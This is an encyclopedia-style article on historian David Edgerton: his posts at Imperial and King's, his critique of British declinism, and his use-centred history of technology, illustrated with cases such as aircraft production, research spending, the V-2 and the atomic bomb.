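# David Edgerton, historian of technology and of modern Britain

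## Education, university posts and honours

David Edgerton (born 1959) is a historian of technology and of twentieth-century Britain. He holds two chairs at King's College London, in the history of science and technology and in modern British history. Historians of Britain know him for attacking declinism, the belief that twentieth-century Britain failed economically and technically. Declinists usually blame this failure on the country's culture, its elite or its welfare spending. Historians of technology know him for asking what machines people actually used, and in what quantity, while most of the discipline had asked when machines were new. Valentines Álvarez and Sastre Juan (2011), in *Interview with Professor David Edgerton, CHoSTM (Imperial College London)*, called him one of the most original and best-known historians of technology. Both had been visiting students at his research centre,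 so they were hardly neutral.

The history of technology studies the tools, machines and techniques that people have made and used. Edgerton is wary of the word "technology". He told Valentines Álvarez and Sastre Juan that he did not know what technology is, and that people think more intelligently, and with more regard to evidence, when they think about "things". Much of his work depends on distinguishing three stages in the history of a thing: invention, when it is devised; innovation, when it is first used; and use, which covers all later employment. Use can continue for a century or more, and can grow long after the thing is no longer a novelty.

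He set out what follows from this in Oxford University Press' *A Few Questions for David Edgerton* (2007). In an innovation-centred history, electricity belongs to the decades around 1900 and the atomic bomb to the 1940s, and each then drops out of the story. In a use-centred history, the historian follows a technology through its whole life and asks, among other things, when people used it most. Horse power on American farms, for example, peaked around 1915, well into what most people think of as the age of the engine. The historian also has to deal with maintenance, which hardly arises if the story stops soon after the first use, and can ask how much a technology mattered, where innovation-centred historians tend to assume the answer. Edgerton still wanted historians to study invention. He thought the usual histories covered it poorly too, because most inventions fail and these histories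 pick out the ones that became famous. He objects to historians treating invention and use as the same subject.

Edgerton's other target is declinism. The Times Higher Education review *Industry's quick, quick, slow* (1998) describes its technological form as the belief that British industry fell behind that of other industrial countries after 1870 because it failed to develop and exploit new technologies. The reference entry *Edgerton, David 1959-* credits declinism's popularity to two well-known books, Martin Wiener's *English Culture and the Decline of the Industrial Spirit* (1981) and Correlli Barnett's *The Audit of War* (1986). Both came out while Edgerton was a student or a very junior lecturer, and he has spent much of his career arguing with them.

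### From chemistry to history

Edgerton was born in Montevideo, Uruguay. According to *Professor David Edgerton* (St John's College, Oxford), he entered the college in 1977 to read chemistry. He took his BA in 1981 and completed a PhD in history at Imperial College London in 1986.

The University of Manchester hired Edgerton in 1984 as a lecturer in the economics of science and technology. According to *Edgerton, David 1959-*, he moved the next year to a lectureship at an Institute for Science and Technology there, and from 1988 to 1992 he lectured in the history of science and technology. He also sat on the council of the British Society for the History of Science from 1988 to 1991. He had been a chemist and had taught economics before he held a post with "history" in its title, and his first prize was for economic history.

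Edgerton shared the T.S. Ashton Prize with Sally Horrocks for "British industrial research and development before 1945". The Economic History Society gives the prize for the best article accepted by its journal, the *Economic History Review*, from an author who is new to the field or recently finished a doctorate. The article's subject is central to declinism, because if Britain had neglected technology, its firms would be expected to have neglected research. *Edgerton, David 1959-* dates the award to 1992, but the Economic History Society's *T.S. Ashton Prize* lists it under 1993, which is more likely to be right because the society awards the prize. The article came out in 1994. Under the present rules the prize goes to work accepted in the previous calendar year, whether or not it has appeared in print, which may explain the earlier date.

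### The Centre at Imperial

Imperial, a university devoted mainly to science and engineering, had taught the history of science and technology since 1963 and added the history of medicine in 1992. In 1993 Edgerton became founding director of its Centre for the History of Science, Technology and Medicine, which he ran until 2003. The Centre's present home and his Oxford college both date his directorship from 1993, but *Centre for the History of Science, Technology and Medicine* (2006), from Imperial's archive, puts the founding in 1994.

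King's College London, which later took over the Centre, described its purpose in *Top history department moves to King's* (2012) as studying the three subjects of its title together and applying them to large questions of history and policy. Edgerton gave a sharper account of the thinking in his 2011 interview, where he distinguished two projects. One uses episodes from the past to illustrate what science is like, such as how a laboratory settles a disputed result. The other, writing the history of science, asks what science amounted to in a given place and time. He thought the first worthwhile, but said the second would change history in general. Ordinary history books already cover science and technology, but they rely on dubious accounts that historians have inherited and seldom checked.

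In 2001 the Lisbet Rausing Charitable Trust, now Arcadia, gave the Centre an endowment to train people in this way. Lisbet Rausing wanted to honour her father, the industrialist Hans Rausing, and Imperial renamed its existing chair in the history of science and technology after him. Edgerton became Hans Rausing Professor in 2002. According to King's College London's *The power of endowment* (2025), the rest of the endowment's income supports graduate students from around the world, who can take a master's degree and then a doctorate on one scholarship. Many of them would have struggled to find funding from British sources.

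More than 45 people have earned doctorates at the Centre, 18 of them as Rausing scholars. King's College London highlights three. Hermione Giffard worked on the history of British and German jet engines, Tom Kelsey on Britain's technological ambitions after the Second World War, and Galina Shyndriayeva on perfume research, which was important to the development of chemistry. King's wrote this account to encourage donors, so its claim that Giffard "transformed" her subject should be discounted somewhat. The choice of topics is more revealing, since Giffard and Kelsey both took up British technical power, Edgerton's own subject since his first book, and perfume is the kind of unglamorous subject that a historian looking for great inventions would overlook.

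The Centre also attracted established researchers and visitors. Jaume Sastre Juan and Jaume Valentines Álvarez, who conducted the 2011 interview, came as doctoral students in 2009 and 2010. Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of science and technology now at the national research centre in Paris, previously worked at Imperial, according to Verso Books' *Jean-Baptiste Fressoz*, which does not mention the Centre.

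### A research fellowship and a lecture on policy

Edgerton held a Major Research Fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust from 2006 to 2009. The trust, a British charity, gives these fellowships to established scholars in the humanities and social sciences so they can take time off from teaching to finish a large research project. Early in the fellowship he told Oxford University Press that his next book would be a new account of science, technology and industry in Britain during the Second World War. It appeared in 2011 as *Britain's War Machine*.

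Near the end of the fellowship he gave the Royal Society's Wilkins-Bernal-Medawar Prize Lecture, which comes with a medal. The lecture is on the history, philosophy or social function of science, and according to the Science Museum's *Heroes of science*, its name commemorates three fellows of the society, John Wilkins, J. D. Bernal and Peter Medawar. Bernal had published a famous book, *The Social Function of Science*, in 1939, and Edgerton called his lecture "The social function of history".

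He argued, as the summary in the Royal Society's *The social function of history* (2009) sets it out, that people who talk about science talk mostly about the future, in promises or in threats, and yet lean heavily on stories about the past when they make policy. They hold that earlier policies failed and that the country must learn the lesson. If the stories are wrong, so is the lesson. He offered three corrections:

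- The "Haldane Principle" is the rule that researchers, and not ministers, should decide which research the state pays for. Its defenders trace it to the politician R. B. Haldane, early in the twentieth century. Edgerton said that Haldane did not invent it and that the idea appeared only in the 1960s.
- Nuclear physicists did not run Britain's wartime atomic bomb project. Wallace Akers did, an industrial chemist whom hardly anyone remembers.
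- Sir Henry Tizard, the well-known scientific adviser, did not believe in the "linear model", on which money put into research comes out at the other end as new products and growth. Tizard thought that Britain probably spent too much on research.

The point about Haldane defeats the argument that the principle has served Britain for a century, but not the argument that ministers are bad at picking research. The case of Tizard is a stronger challenge. He was a leading member of the older generation, and he was more sceptical than many of his successors that research would produce growth. That contradicts a common story in science policy, in which the older generation was naive about this and a later one knows better. If an industrial chemist, Akers, ran the project, then the bomb looks less like a triumph of pure physics and more like a job for industry, and it is the wrong example of what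 physicists can do when the state leaves them alone.

Edgerton concluded that historians should be central to science policy, because their training teaches them that nobody knows the future. He repeated the point in 2011, telling Valentines Álvarez and Sastre Juan that historians are experts on the future because they know "that it hasn't happened yet". In the same interview, he was much more pessimistic about what historians can achieve. He expected that none of those who try to change the minds of the public or the elite would really succeed, since history supplies only a tiny part of what people know and believe. He thought that historians have their greatest influence through teaching. The two positions are compatible, since policy-makers can need advice that they are unlikely to take, but the lecture alone would give a reader higher hopes than Edgerton seems to have had.

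### The move to King's

The Centre left Imperial even though it had ranked first in the country for history in the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which Britain's funding bodies graded university research. It had only five people. Research Professional News reported in 2012, in *Research group likely to head to King's in London reshuffle*, that Imperial had begun a review out of concern that so small a group might not be able to keep its position. In April that year the college decided to help the Centre transfer elsewhere, and on 1 August it closed the humanities department to which the Centre belonged.

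Reactions to the Centre's departure varied. Robert Winston, the embryologist and Imperial's professor of science and society, thought the historians were of the highest calibre but "terribly internalised", with a poor record of working with the rest of the college. John Forrester, who headed the department of history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, called it a sad day for the field and worried about how much humanities research Imperial would continue to do. Felicity Mellor, who led Imperial's master's course in science communication, said that most of the old department's academic weight was leaving with the Centre. Edgerton declined an interview with Research Professional News.

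The two universities presented the transfer, announced in December 2012, as the result of a search for the best long-term academic home. That is probably part of the reason, since a group of five historians has more company in a large history department, but the wider pattern at Imperial suggests that the college was also shedding subjects it no longer wanted. Times Higher Education's *Imperial translation unit moves to UCL* (2013) described the translation unit as the second to leave the disbanded department, and Imperial had found that unit "not integral" to its academic strategy. Winston's criticism fits this pattern too. Even a group that publishes the best history in the country can lack support among the engineers when the college reorganises.

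The Centre moved from Imperial to King's in August 2013. *Imperial history centre officially moves to King's College* (Research Professional News, 2012) gives its time at Imperial as twenty years. King's agreed to make two new appointments and start a new master's degree, with up to five full studentships, and Arcadia provided an endowment of over £2.5 million for master's and doctoral students. That sum included funds Arcadia had already endowed, so a good part of it seems to be old Rausing money that moved with the Centre. Edgerton, who had stopped being director ten years earlier but led the move, called the commitment by King's the most important investment in the subject in a generation.

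The arrangement suited his stated views on the discipline. In the 2011 interview he had called specialist training and centres essential for the serious study of knowledge and of material things. He had also said that a book on, for instance, how Britain fared in the Second World War ought to treat economics, politics and science together. A specialist centre inside a general history department allows for both, and King's College London now stresses, in *Centre for the History of Science, Technology and Medicine*, that the Centre is fully integrated into the department. In a later statement of research strategy, King's described the history of science, technology and medicine as a new area of expertise that it had set out to deepen after the transfer.

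### Chairs and fellowships since 2013

At King's, Edgerton kept the Hans Rausing chair and also became Professor of Modern British History. He co-directed the university's Sir Michael Howard Centre for the History of War. Outside the university, he has chaired the judges of the Orwell Prize for Political Writing and joined the council of the Architectural Association. He writes regularly for the *Guardian* and the *New Statesman*, mostly about current politics.

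The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected Edgerton a fellow in 2021, an honour that recognises distinguished scholarship over a career. The academy's *Professor David Edgerton FBA* places him in its history section and lists his work on technology and production, the politics and economy of the United Kingdom, war, and research policy. In 2024 he began a fellowship at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute that hosts scholars working on their own projects. His project is a global history of production since 1900, according to the institute's *David Edgerton, PhD*.

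He remains at King's. In 2026 the British Academy and King's College London's *Professor David Edgerton FBA* both listed him as holding the two professorships.

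## From England and the Aeroplane to The Rise and Fall of the British Nation

### The case for decline

Britain lost economic ground to other countries for most of the twentieth century. Edgerton has never denied this, but he disputes the reasons given by other historians, above all Martin Wiener and Correlli Barnett.

Wiener, an American, blamed culture. He argued that the English elite's literary yearning for the countryside led it to look down on industry, science and technology, and that successful manufacturers copied the landowners and stopped behaving like manufacturers. Barnett, a conservative military historian, made a harsher case in *The Audit of War*, arguing that Britain had neglected technology and technical training for over a century and had nearly lost the Second World War as a result. According to Purdue (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of the British Nation*, Barnett also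 argued that Labour governments after the war spent money on welfare, in search of a "New Jerusalem", when they should have been restructuring industry.

This belief was plausible. Britain industrialised first and others then caught up, which seems to call for an explanation peculiar to Britain, such as a ruling class that disliked factories. Barnett also had documents, including wartime officials' own estimates of how long British factories took to build an aircraft. The left had its own version. In 1964 the Marxist historian Perry Anderson argued that Britain's industrialists had merged with its aristocracy into a class of gentleman amateurs, whose habits had become fixed by the early twentieth century. In *Why the left must abandon the myth of British decline*, Edgerton (2021) called Anderson the country's greatest and most longstanding declinist, and meant it partly as a compliment.

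Ministers took Barnett seriously. Keeley (1992), in *Ahead in the air*, credited *The Audit of War* more than anything else for the Conservative government's City Technology Colleges and its addition of technology to the national curriculum. If Barnett had the history wrong, his errors had already affected education policy.

### England and the Aeroplane

Edgerton published his first book, *England and the Aeroplane* (1991), while a lecturer at Manchester. It is an essay of little more than a hundred pages on a single industry. Aviation was a shrewd choice, because an elite that disliked modern machines should have neglected the aeroplane. Barnett said that it had, and that disarmament and tight budgets between the wars left Britain with an aircraft industry only "in tiny quantities".

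Edgerton answered with his own figures. According to *Edgerton, David 1959-*, he showed that England had the largest aircraft industry in the world in the 1920s, and that well into the 1970s only the United States and the Soviet Union had a larger share of the market. In 1940, the year of the Battle of Britain, British factories made 50 per cent more airframes and engines than German factories. Keeley picked out many of the supporting figures, including that by 1930 one company, Bristol, supplied the main engine for nearly half the world's airlines, and that by 1934 at least eleven airframe makers each employed more than 1,000 workers.

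Spending on aircraft is also evidence against the claim that Britain disarmed. The Royal Air Force spent £6.9 million on aircraft in 1924 and £8.7 million in 1932, and because prices fell over those years, the real increase was larger. Rearmament then raised the figure from £9 million in 1935 to £56 million in 1938.

The state was responsible for most of this. By the mid-1920s the Air Ministry was spending £1.34 million a year on research and development, more than the chemical company ICI (£0.59 million) and the government department responsible for civil research (£0.38 million) combined. G. C. Peden, reviewing the book in *Business History*, called it a tour de force and pointed business historians especially to Edgerton's account of the industry as "largely a creation of the state". Governments' decisions about ownership did not always match their politics. According to the publisher's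 synopsis at Blackwell's, a famous aircraft firm was taken into public ownership during the war, while the Labour government of 1945 to 1951, which nationalised much else, "privatized" aircraft plants and the design of jet engines.

Maurice Kirby, in the *Business History Review*, asked how anyone could reconcile an industry that successive governments had nurtured with an anti-industrial bias or an obsession with welfare. The question is awkward for both Wiener and Barnett, because an elite that despised machines would probably not have paid for so many of them, and a state that put welfare first would have spent the money elsewhere.

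Edgerton's explanation for this spending is liberal militarism, a term suggested to him by a colleague, Steve Sturdy. In *Liberal Militarism and the British State*, Edgerton (1991) set out to explain why Britain kept going to war even though it looked unmilitary, with no conscription since the 1950s and generals who kept out of politics. He argued that the British way of war relies on technology. A country that does not want a mass army needs machines instead, and it needs a state full of technical experts to get them. It can then use the machines against the enemy's civilians and industry as well as its forces, as Britain did with the bomber. Anyone who judges militarism by the number of men in uniform will miss this kind, because the money is spent on machines. In 1932, the air force spent £8.7 million on aircraft, while the army spent £1.8 million on armaments.

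The English were also keen on flying, which does not fit the picture of a backward-looking elite. Many enthusiasts were on the far right. Lady Houston, who paid for the British entry in the 1931 Schneider Trophy seaplane race, gave £200,000 to the British Union of Fascists, and C. G. Grey, the editor of *The Aeroplane*, openly admired fascism. Liberals also had hopes for the aeroplane, and in the 1930s some wanted the League of Nations to replace national air forces with an international air police.

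In *A Reply to David Edgerton*, Barnett quoted the official history of war production, which described the aircraft firms of about 1934 as living in "chronic penury" on work that the Air Ministry rationed out. He added that they built no all-metal monoplanes at that time and exported only light aircraft of obsolescent design. Edgerton replied that this merely restated the position he was attacking. The two men agreed that the industry depended on the Air Ministry, which Barnett saw as weakness and Edgerton as policy. But a large industry can still build old-fashioned aircraft, and Edgerton's short reply did not deal with that.

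They also argued over productivity. Barnett cited a ministry calculation of March 1944 that British factories would need 17,000 man-hours to build a Heinkel 111 bomber, against 12,000 in Germany, and 4,300 to build a Messerschmitt 109 fighter, against 3,900. Edgerton said it was clear from the file itself that the figures were dubious. Even if they are right, the gap is about 40 per cent for the bomber and 10 per cent for the fighter, well short of a national catastrophe. Germany's lower output in 1940 does not settle the question in Edgerton's favour, because a country can build more aircraft by putting more people to work on them. Edgerton did say, relying on the historian Richard Overy, that British productivity was ahead at the start of the war.

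Friendlier readers had other doubts. Keeley complained that Edgerton had put the data in the notes, where the readers who most needed convincing would have to search for them, and thought that refuting Barnett conclusively would take a book on the whole of British industry. An aviation historian who reviewed the book on Airminded, in a post also titled *England and the Aeroplane* (2005), accepted the case about aviation but was less sure that it made Britain a warfare state. Ramsay, in another piece of the same title, enjoyed the attack on the declinists but asked a question to which Edgerton had no real answer in 1991: if Britain was such a technological nation in the 1950s and 1960s, why could its engineers and manufacturers not stop later governments from freeing the City of London, the financial centre, at industry's expense?

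### Did Britain spend too little on research?

*Science, Technology and the British Industrial 'Decline', 1870–1970* (1996) came close to the wider book Keeley had wanted. Edgerton set out its main figures for general readers in *Myths of decline* (1996). Declinists had said that Britain trained too few scientists, kept them out of power and spent too little on research. Edgerton compared Britain with the countries that were supposed to have done better.

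| | Britain | Germany | France | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and technologists as a share of graduates, mid-1950s | 44% | 34% | 29% | 26% | – |
| Most senior civil servants with a scientific, mathematical or technical education, early 1970s | 26% | 14% | – | 10% | – |
| Research and development that firms paid for themselves, relative to American firms, mid-1960s | 15% | 14% | 10% | – | 10% |

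The last row is the most important. Specialists in science policy knew that British industry did a lot of research, but they pointed out that the government paid for much of it, for weapons and for prestige projects such as the airliner Concorde. Excluding that money, they said, British firms spent less than German and Japanese ones. Edgerton excluded it and found that British firms still spent more until the late 1960s. Their lead over Germany was so small that it is better called a tie, but even a tie contradicts the claim that Britain neglected research.

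It also casts doubt on a belief that most declinists took for granted, that the more a country spends on research, the faster it grows. Germany and Japan grew faster than Britain in those decades, though German firms spent no more on research than British ones and Japanese firms spent a good deal less. Edgerton concluded that research is far from the main reason some economies grow faster than others, and added that economists and civil servants had known this in the 1960s. He did not say that research is useless, and a handful of rich countries could not show that it is. Poorer countries could perhaps grow quickly by adopting what others had invented. But the comparison rules out the promise that Britain would regain its old place in the world just by paying for more laboratories.

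Left-wing economists argued that military research had used up scientists and money that civil industry needed. Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, answered that civil research was exceptionally high anyway. This is a good answer to the claim that the military starved civil industry of research, but it doesn't show how much more civil research there would have been without military research.

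Edgerton has pointed out ever since that, as a matter of arithmetic, Britain's share of the world economy falls when other countries industrialise, even if Britain does everything right. He says Britain's relative decline was fastest during the Second World War and the long boom after it, when the country was doing especially well. He accepts that British failings explain a small part of the decline, but he thinks declinists mistook that part for the whole and then looked for its causes in the years before 1914, when Britain was the richest country in Europe.

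### Warfare State and the anti-historians

When Edgerton told people that his next book was called *Warfare State*, they tended to hear "welfare state" and say how interesting it sounded. *New Left Review* once made the same mistake in its index. Edgerton said in *The might of the military tendency* (Richards, 2005) that such slips underlined his thesis.

In *Warfare State: Britain, 1920–1970* (2005), Edgerton extended his argument about aircraft to the whole apparatus of arms, research and administration. He disputed the claim, made in most histories, that Britain had more or less disarmed between the wars. His 2008 summary quoted a Liberal Party report of 1928 that treated defence spending as an insurance premium. The premium was 2 per cent of national income in the late nineteenth century, 3½ per cent in 1913 and still 3 per cent in 1928, when Britain had no obvious enemy. The arms industry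 employed at least 84,000 people before rearmament began.

Britain also sold arms abroad on a large scale. In the mid-1930s the Communist Party told a royal commission that Britain was the world's largest arms exporter, and Edgerton wrote that "the communists were right." Sir Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, tried hard to disprove the party's claim. He chose 1934, left out sales within the empire, and put Britain's share of the trade at 11.1 per cent. He did not mention that, by the same method, Britain had led the world in 1929, 1930 and 1931, with as much as 28.1 per cent. Neither side counted warships or military aircraft, which were important British exports.

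The other half of the case is about scientists and engineers, who could make whole careers inside the state, in a line of ministries that ran from the Air Ministry to the Ministry of Technology of the 1960s. The armed forces had their own research establishments, and the public sector developed radar, jet engines and the explosive RDX. K. C. Epstein, reviewing the book in *International Journal*, found it comic that Harold Wilson's Labour government set up the Ministry of Technology because it believed Britain was anti-technological, then discovered once in office that the country was not.

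Edgerton argues that many historians missed all this because they had been reading "anti-history", writing that sets out to explain why Britain lacked something and in the process garbles the record of what it had. His main example is C. P. Snow, a scientist turned novelist, who claimed in *The Two Cultures* (1959) that literary intellectuals ran the country and scientists had no say. Edgerton lectured on Snow as an anti-historian in 1997 and returned to the subject in *Warfare State*. He had already pointed out in *Myths of decline* that Snow's scientists were all academic physicists, with no chemists or engineers, and that Snow used novelists to represent every lawyer, economist and clergyman in the elite. Snow left out weapons scientists altogether. In *England and the Aeroplane*, Edgerton had written that Wilson saw what Snow could not bear to see, "the deeply warlike orientation of English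 science and technology".

Edgerton argues that the fame of C. P. Snow's *The Two Cultures* refutes its thesis. If literary intellectuals really ignored science, they would have ignored the book, but they made it a standard reference. The argument is neat and funny but only half fair, since people can enjoy hearing that they are ignorant and still not learn any science.

Thane (2006), in *Warfare State*, took Edgerton to be asking historians to give warfare its due alongside welfare, without dropping the term "welfare state". That seems the safer reading. A premium of 3 per cent, slightly lower than in 1913, shows that Britain had not disarmed, but not that arms were the main business of the state.

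*Britain's War Machine* (2011) applied the same approach to the Second World War. Edgerton described a rich and confident country, backed by an empire and the world's trade, whose leaders in 1940 expected to win. According to a review in *Reviews in History*, he also showed that food was plentiful despite rationing and that Britain had the largest atomic bomb project until 1943. The review is close to adulatory, but it also notes that much of the military spending of 1940 and 1941 was wasted and that expensive air defences failed to protect the cities from bombing.

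### A nation from 1945 to the 1980s

*The Rise and Fall of the British Nation* (2018) is the largest of these books and the one critics have debated most. Edgerton makes the initially implausible claim that a British nation emerged only after the Second World War and had disappeared by the end of the 1980s.

Edgerton mostly uses "nation" to mean an economy and a politics that stop at the border. Edwardian Britain was instead the centre of an empire and of a free-trading world economy, and it bought its food wherever food was cheapest. In Merrick's retelling in *Gilding Postwar Britain*, the break came with the war and the Labour government that followed. Britain lost or sold two-fifths of its business assets abroad. Labour nationalised major industries, giving the state control of half of domestic investment, and kept out imports with tariffs and controls. Farmers grew food that the country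 had once imported. Britain's exposure to the world economy kept falling until the late 1960s. The warfare state continued inside the new nation, since the largest rise in public spending between the 1930s and the early 1950s went to the armed forces, not social services.

Edgerton also judges it a success. Newton (2019) lists motorways, power stations, productive farms and between 300,000 and 400,000 new houses in most years from the 1950s to the 1970s, with full employment and falling inequality. Margaret Thatcher's governments then dismantled the national economy by selling the public industries, abolishing controls on moving money abroad and letting foreign owners in. Growth after 1979 was slower than before. Edgerton's answer to Ramsay is that the technological nation ended because part of the upper class turned against it in the 1970s, in what Edgerton calls a "rulers' revolt", and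 not because of some old weakness.

Newton admired the book but found this explanation thin. He asked why the rebels revolted if, as Edgerton himself shows, most of what they complained of was imaginary. Newton's explanation includes neoliberalism, which he defines as a project of the corporate class to curb the power of labour, and which was under way in many countries at once. He also thought Edgerton underplayed what changed in the 1940s. Edgerton stresses how much of the welfare state existed before the war, but pre-war insurance had left many women uncovered, and they could now see a doctor without paying.

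Edgerton's date for the birth of the British nation drew the most criticism. Purdue called the claim "astonishing", and *In defence of the nation* (2018), a review in spiked, argued that Edgerton's own research undermined it, because his pages on the years before 1945 already show a strong national state. Anderson, in *Edgerton's Britain*, made the more fundamental complaint that Edgerton never explains what he means by a nation. This is the best of the objections. The figures for trade and ownership support Edgerton's dates quite well if a nation is a protected economy, but not if it is a people who think of themselves as one, and the book's title leads readers to expect more than a history of trade policy.

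Anderson also found it odd that a historian who insists that decline is relative included no table comparing Britain's performance with that of its competitors. In the rest of the essay, which appeared in Spanish as *La Gran Bretaña de Edgerton* (2022), he accused Edgerton of praising the economy in one chapter and recording its collapse in another without explaining the change. He thought finance was missing from the account. In his view, the City had flourished throughout, and its pull towards the rest of the world connected the Edwardian empire with Thatcher.

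Edgerton had argued a few months earlier, in the 2021 essay, that this connection is false. In his view, the City kept its name and location but changed in nearly every other way. Before 1914, British capitalists there did the world's business. After 1945 the City turned inwards and held much more British government debt than overseas debt, and after Thatcher it was a place where the world's capitalists did their own business. This argument answers the charge of neglect better than the book does, which Anderson criticised for giving the City little more than a page.

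Edgerton and Anderson also disagree about whether Brexit is new. Edgerton has called it entirely new. He argues that because foreigners now own so much of British business, the Conservative Party has lost its old tie to a national capitalist class, and business could no longer hold the party back. Anderson accepted the point about ownership but denied that Brexit was new. He noted that Edgerton also attributes the result to older voters' nostalgia for a self-sufficient Britain, and that nostalgia is one way the past affects the present.

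### The argument in current politics

Edgerton draws practical advice from this history. In an interview with the New Statesman (2023) he said that Britain has serious problems but that it is "intellectually disreputable and politically dangerous" to treat them as symptoms of historic decline. He compared the economy to a club at the bottom of the football league, which he suggested should improve steadily and not spend everything on one star. He also wanted less talk of an imminent breakthrough.

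Edgerton and Williams (2025), in *Labour’s conformism is crushing Britain*, apply the argument to Keir Starmer's government just after its autumn Budget. They cite the leaders of the post-war decades, who built the welfare state, gave up the empire and reduced inequality, as proof that a British elite can change the country. Today's ministers, by contrast, offer low taxes, subsidies for investment, deregulation and support for early-stage innovation, which the essay treats as variations on Thatcher's policies, which failed to transform the economy the first time. The doubt about innovation goes back to Edgerton's 1996 book, in which he could not find the link between research and growth that such a policy relies on.

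Parts of the essay come close to the kind of story Edgerton has spent his career attacking. The two write that the supply of "disinterested, altruistic and informed public servants" failed after the 1970s, when the children of the upper middle class went into finance, consultancy and public relations. This account also blames national trouble on a deficient elite, and in 2021 Edgerton had warned that the left falls back on declinism whenever it meets incompetent rulers. He can fairly say that this failure is recent and has recent causes, whereas Wiener and Anderson traced elite failure back to the Victorians. But the evidence is mostly a list of distinguished names set against complaints about glossy government documents.

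The essay is stronger on water. More than 80 per cent of the public want the water companies back in public ownership, according to Edgerton and Williams, and ministers refuse because they want to keep the industry attractive to investors. Households pay by the unit, so the poor pay much the same as the rich out of far smaller incomes. The companies still cannot charge enough to cover both their debts and new pipes.

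## The Shock of the Old and the history of production

Edgerton's figures for Britain raise the question of whether, in general, countries that do more research grow faster. If they do not, then inventing a machine is different from benefiting from it, and a history of inventions will miss much of what machines did. Edgerton examined this worldwide in *The Shock of the Old*, first published in 2006 and reissued in 2019 with a new introduction.

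One of his examples is a record flight in March 2004, when NASA's unmanned X-43A flew for ten seconds at about seven times the speed of sound. The press took it as the latest step in a century of steady advance. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, pointed out that pilots had flown the X-15 rocket plane at 6.7 times the speed of sound in the 1960s, so the flight was news only to people who had forgotten the earlier ones. The B-52 bomber that carried the X-43A into the air dated from the 1950s and had carried X-15s too. The X-43A's engine was a variant of the ramjet, which a British anti-aircraft missile designed in the 1950s had also used.

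### From innovation to use

Edgerton had first put the argument to other historians as ten theses, which he published in French in *De l'innovation aux usages* (1998), in English in *From innovation to use* (1999) and in Spanish in *De la innovación al uso* (2002). He complained that historians in the English-speaking world wrote about innovation and believed they were writing about technology. He saw the same fault in newer work that drew on the sociology of science. Wiebe Bijker's well-known study followed the bicycle only as far as 1890, the plastic Bakelite to 1920 and the fluorescent tube to 1945. Edgerton noticed that English has special words for creating a thing and for its spread, but none for its steady use or decline.

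Edgerton acknowledged that others had objected before him. The theses cite Sir George Clark, who wrote in 1937 that adoption and use are what matter in economic history, and the Swedish historian Svante Lindqvist, whose criticism Edgerton thought the sharpest he knew.

A historian who studies how technology is used has to look at later dates and at more of the world. Steam power, which textbooks put around 1800, was more important in 1900, even in Britain, and British coal consumption peaked in the 1950s. Electricity raised American industrial productivity most in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. Spain, Greece and Argentina, which hardly appear in a history of innovation, have a large place in a history of use. Users are also far more likely than patent-holders to be women, poor or not white.

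### Comparing with the alternative

Counting what people used is only the first step, because a thing can be widely used and matter little. Edgerton's example is the paper clip, which is common in offices but easily replaced by a staple, a pin or a folder. The importance of a technique is its advantage over the best alternative, and this is usually much smaller than its advantage over having nothing.

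He took the test from economic historians, above all Robert Fogel, who estimated the contribution of American railways by comparing them with canals and horse-drawn wagons. In Fogel's rough calculation, railways raised the country's output in 1890 by less than 5 per cent. The economy was growing so fast that without them it would have reached the same output a year or two later.

Many people dislike counterfactual history, and Edgerton agrees that it is unsatisfactory, but he argues that anyone who calls a machine important is already comparing it with an alternative, usually having nothing in its place. He mentions a newspaper article that concluded that a world without computers would barely work. The article described what would happen if every computer suddenly stopped. People who had never had computers would have gone on using punched-card machines, slide rules and rooms full of clerks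 with calculators, which would have worked less well for most purposes and not at all for some. A historian needs to find out how much less well, and for which purposes.

The contraceptive pill shows how the test works when nobody has the figures. The Pill was more effective than its rivals, it was taken separately from sex, and people could talk about it in public. But annual condom sales in Britain had already risen from about 43 million in 1949 to 150 million in the late 1960s, so Edgerton finds it implausible that only the Pill could have made the sexual revolution possible. The Pill did not replace the condom either, and after AIDS appeared, world capacity to make condoms grew from 4.9 billion a year in 1981 to 12 billion in the mid-1990s.

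Steven Shapin, a historian of science who reviewed the book for the New Yorker in 2007, observed in a passage reproduced in Portigal's *Technology evolves with use* that nobody can know how older ways of communicating would have developed if e-mail had not become dominant. This makes all such comparisons less certain, but it mostly supports Edgerton's argument, since better alternatives would have made e-mail even less important.

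The more serious limitation is that the test judges techniques one at a time. Railways and canals each look modest when the other is available, but America would have been much poorer with neither. Small results for individual machines therefore cannot show that machines in general made little difference. Edgerton doesn't say that they do, and he takes it as obvious that technology transformed the twentieth century, though a reader who remembers only the 5 per cent figure might think otherwise.

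### The V-2 rocket

Edgerton's most fully worked-out case is the V-2, the rocket that Germany fired at Allied cities from 1944. It weighed about ten tons and could carry one ton of explosive 200 miles, but only once. A bomber could carry ten times as much over a longer distance, and do so repeatedly. Germany nevertheless made nearly 6,000 V-2s, at a cost of around $500 million. At least 10,000 slave labourers died making the rockets, which killed around 5,000 people. Very crudely, that is two deaths in production and one in use for each V-2. With the same resources, Germany could have built an estimated 24,000 fighter aircraft, or about four for every rocket.

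Edgerton adds that all the V-2s together had less destructive power than a single Allied raid on a city. The claim makes sense only if he means damage done, not weight of explosive. Nearly 6,000 one-ton warheads weigh more than the 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs that, by his own account, would have done as much damage as the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima. A raid could do more damage with less weight because it concentrated its bombs on one place and many of them were incendiaries.

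The 24,000 fighters would also have been less useful than they appear on paper, because they would have needed more fuel. Edgerton reports that American investigators found Allied attacks on synthetic oil plants had crippled German fuel production. The V-2 still looks like a terrible weapon, but building it probably weakened Germany's air defence less than the number of fighters suggests.

Edgerton makes the same argument about the atomic bomb, more provocatively. The United States spent just under $2 billion and had made four bombs by the end of the war, or about $500 million for each city the bombs could destroy. Each could do about as much damage as one large conventional raid. The money would have bought a third more tanks or five times more heavy guns, and he suggests that this might have ended the war sooner. That suggestion depends on the bombs having done little to bring about Japan's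 surrender, the causes of which historians still debate. Edgerton attributes it mainly to the Soviet Union's entry into the war and a change in the terms on offer.

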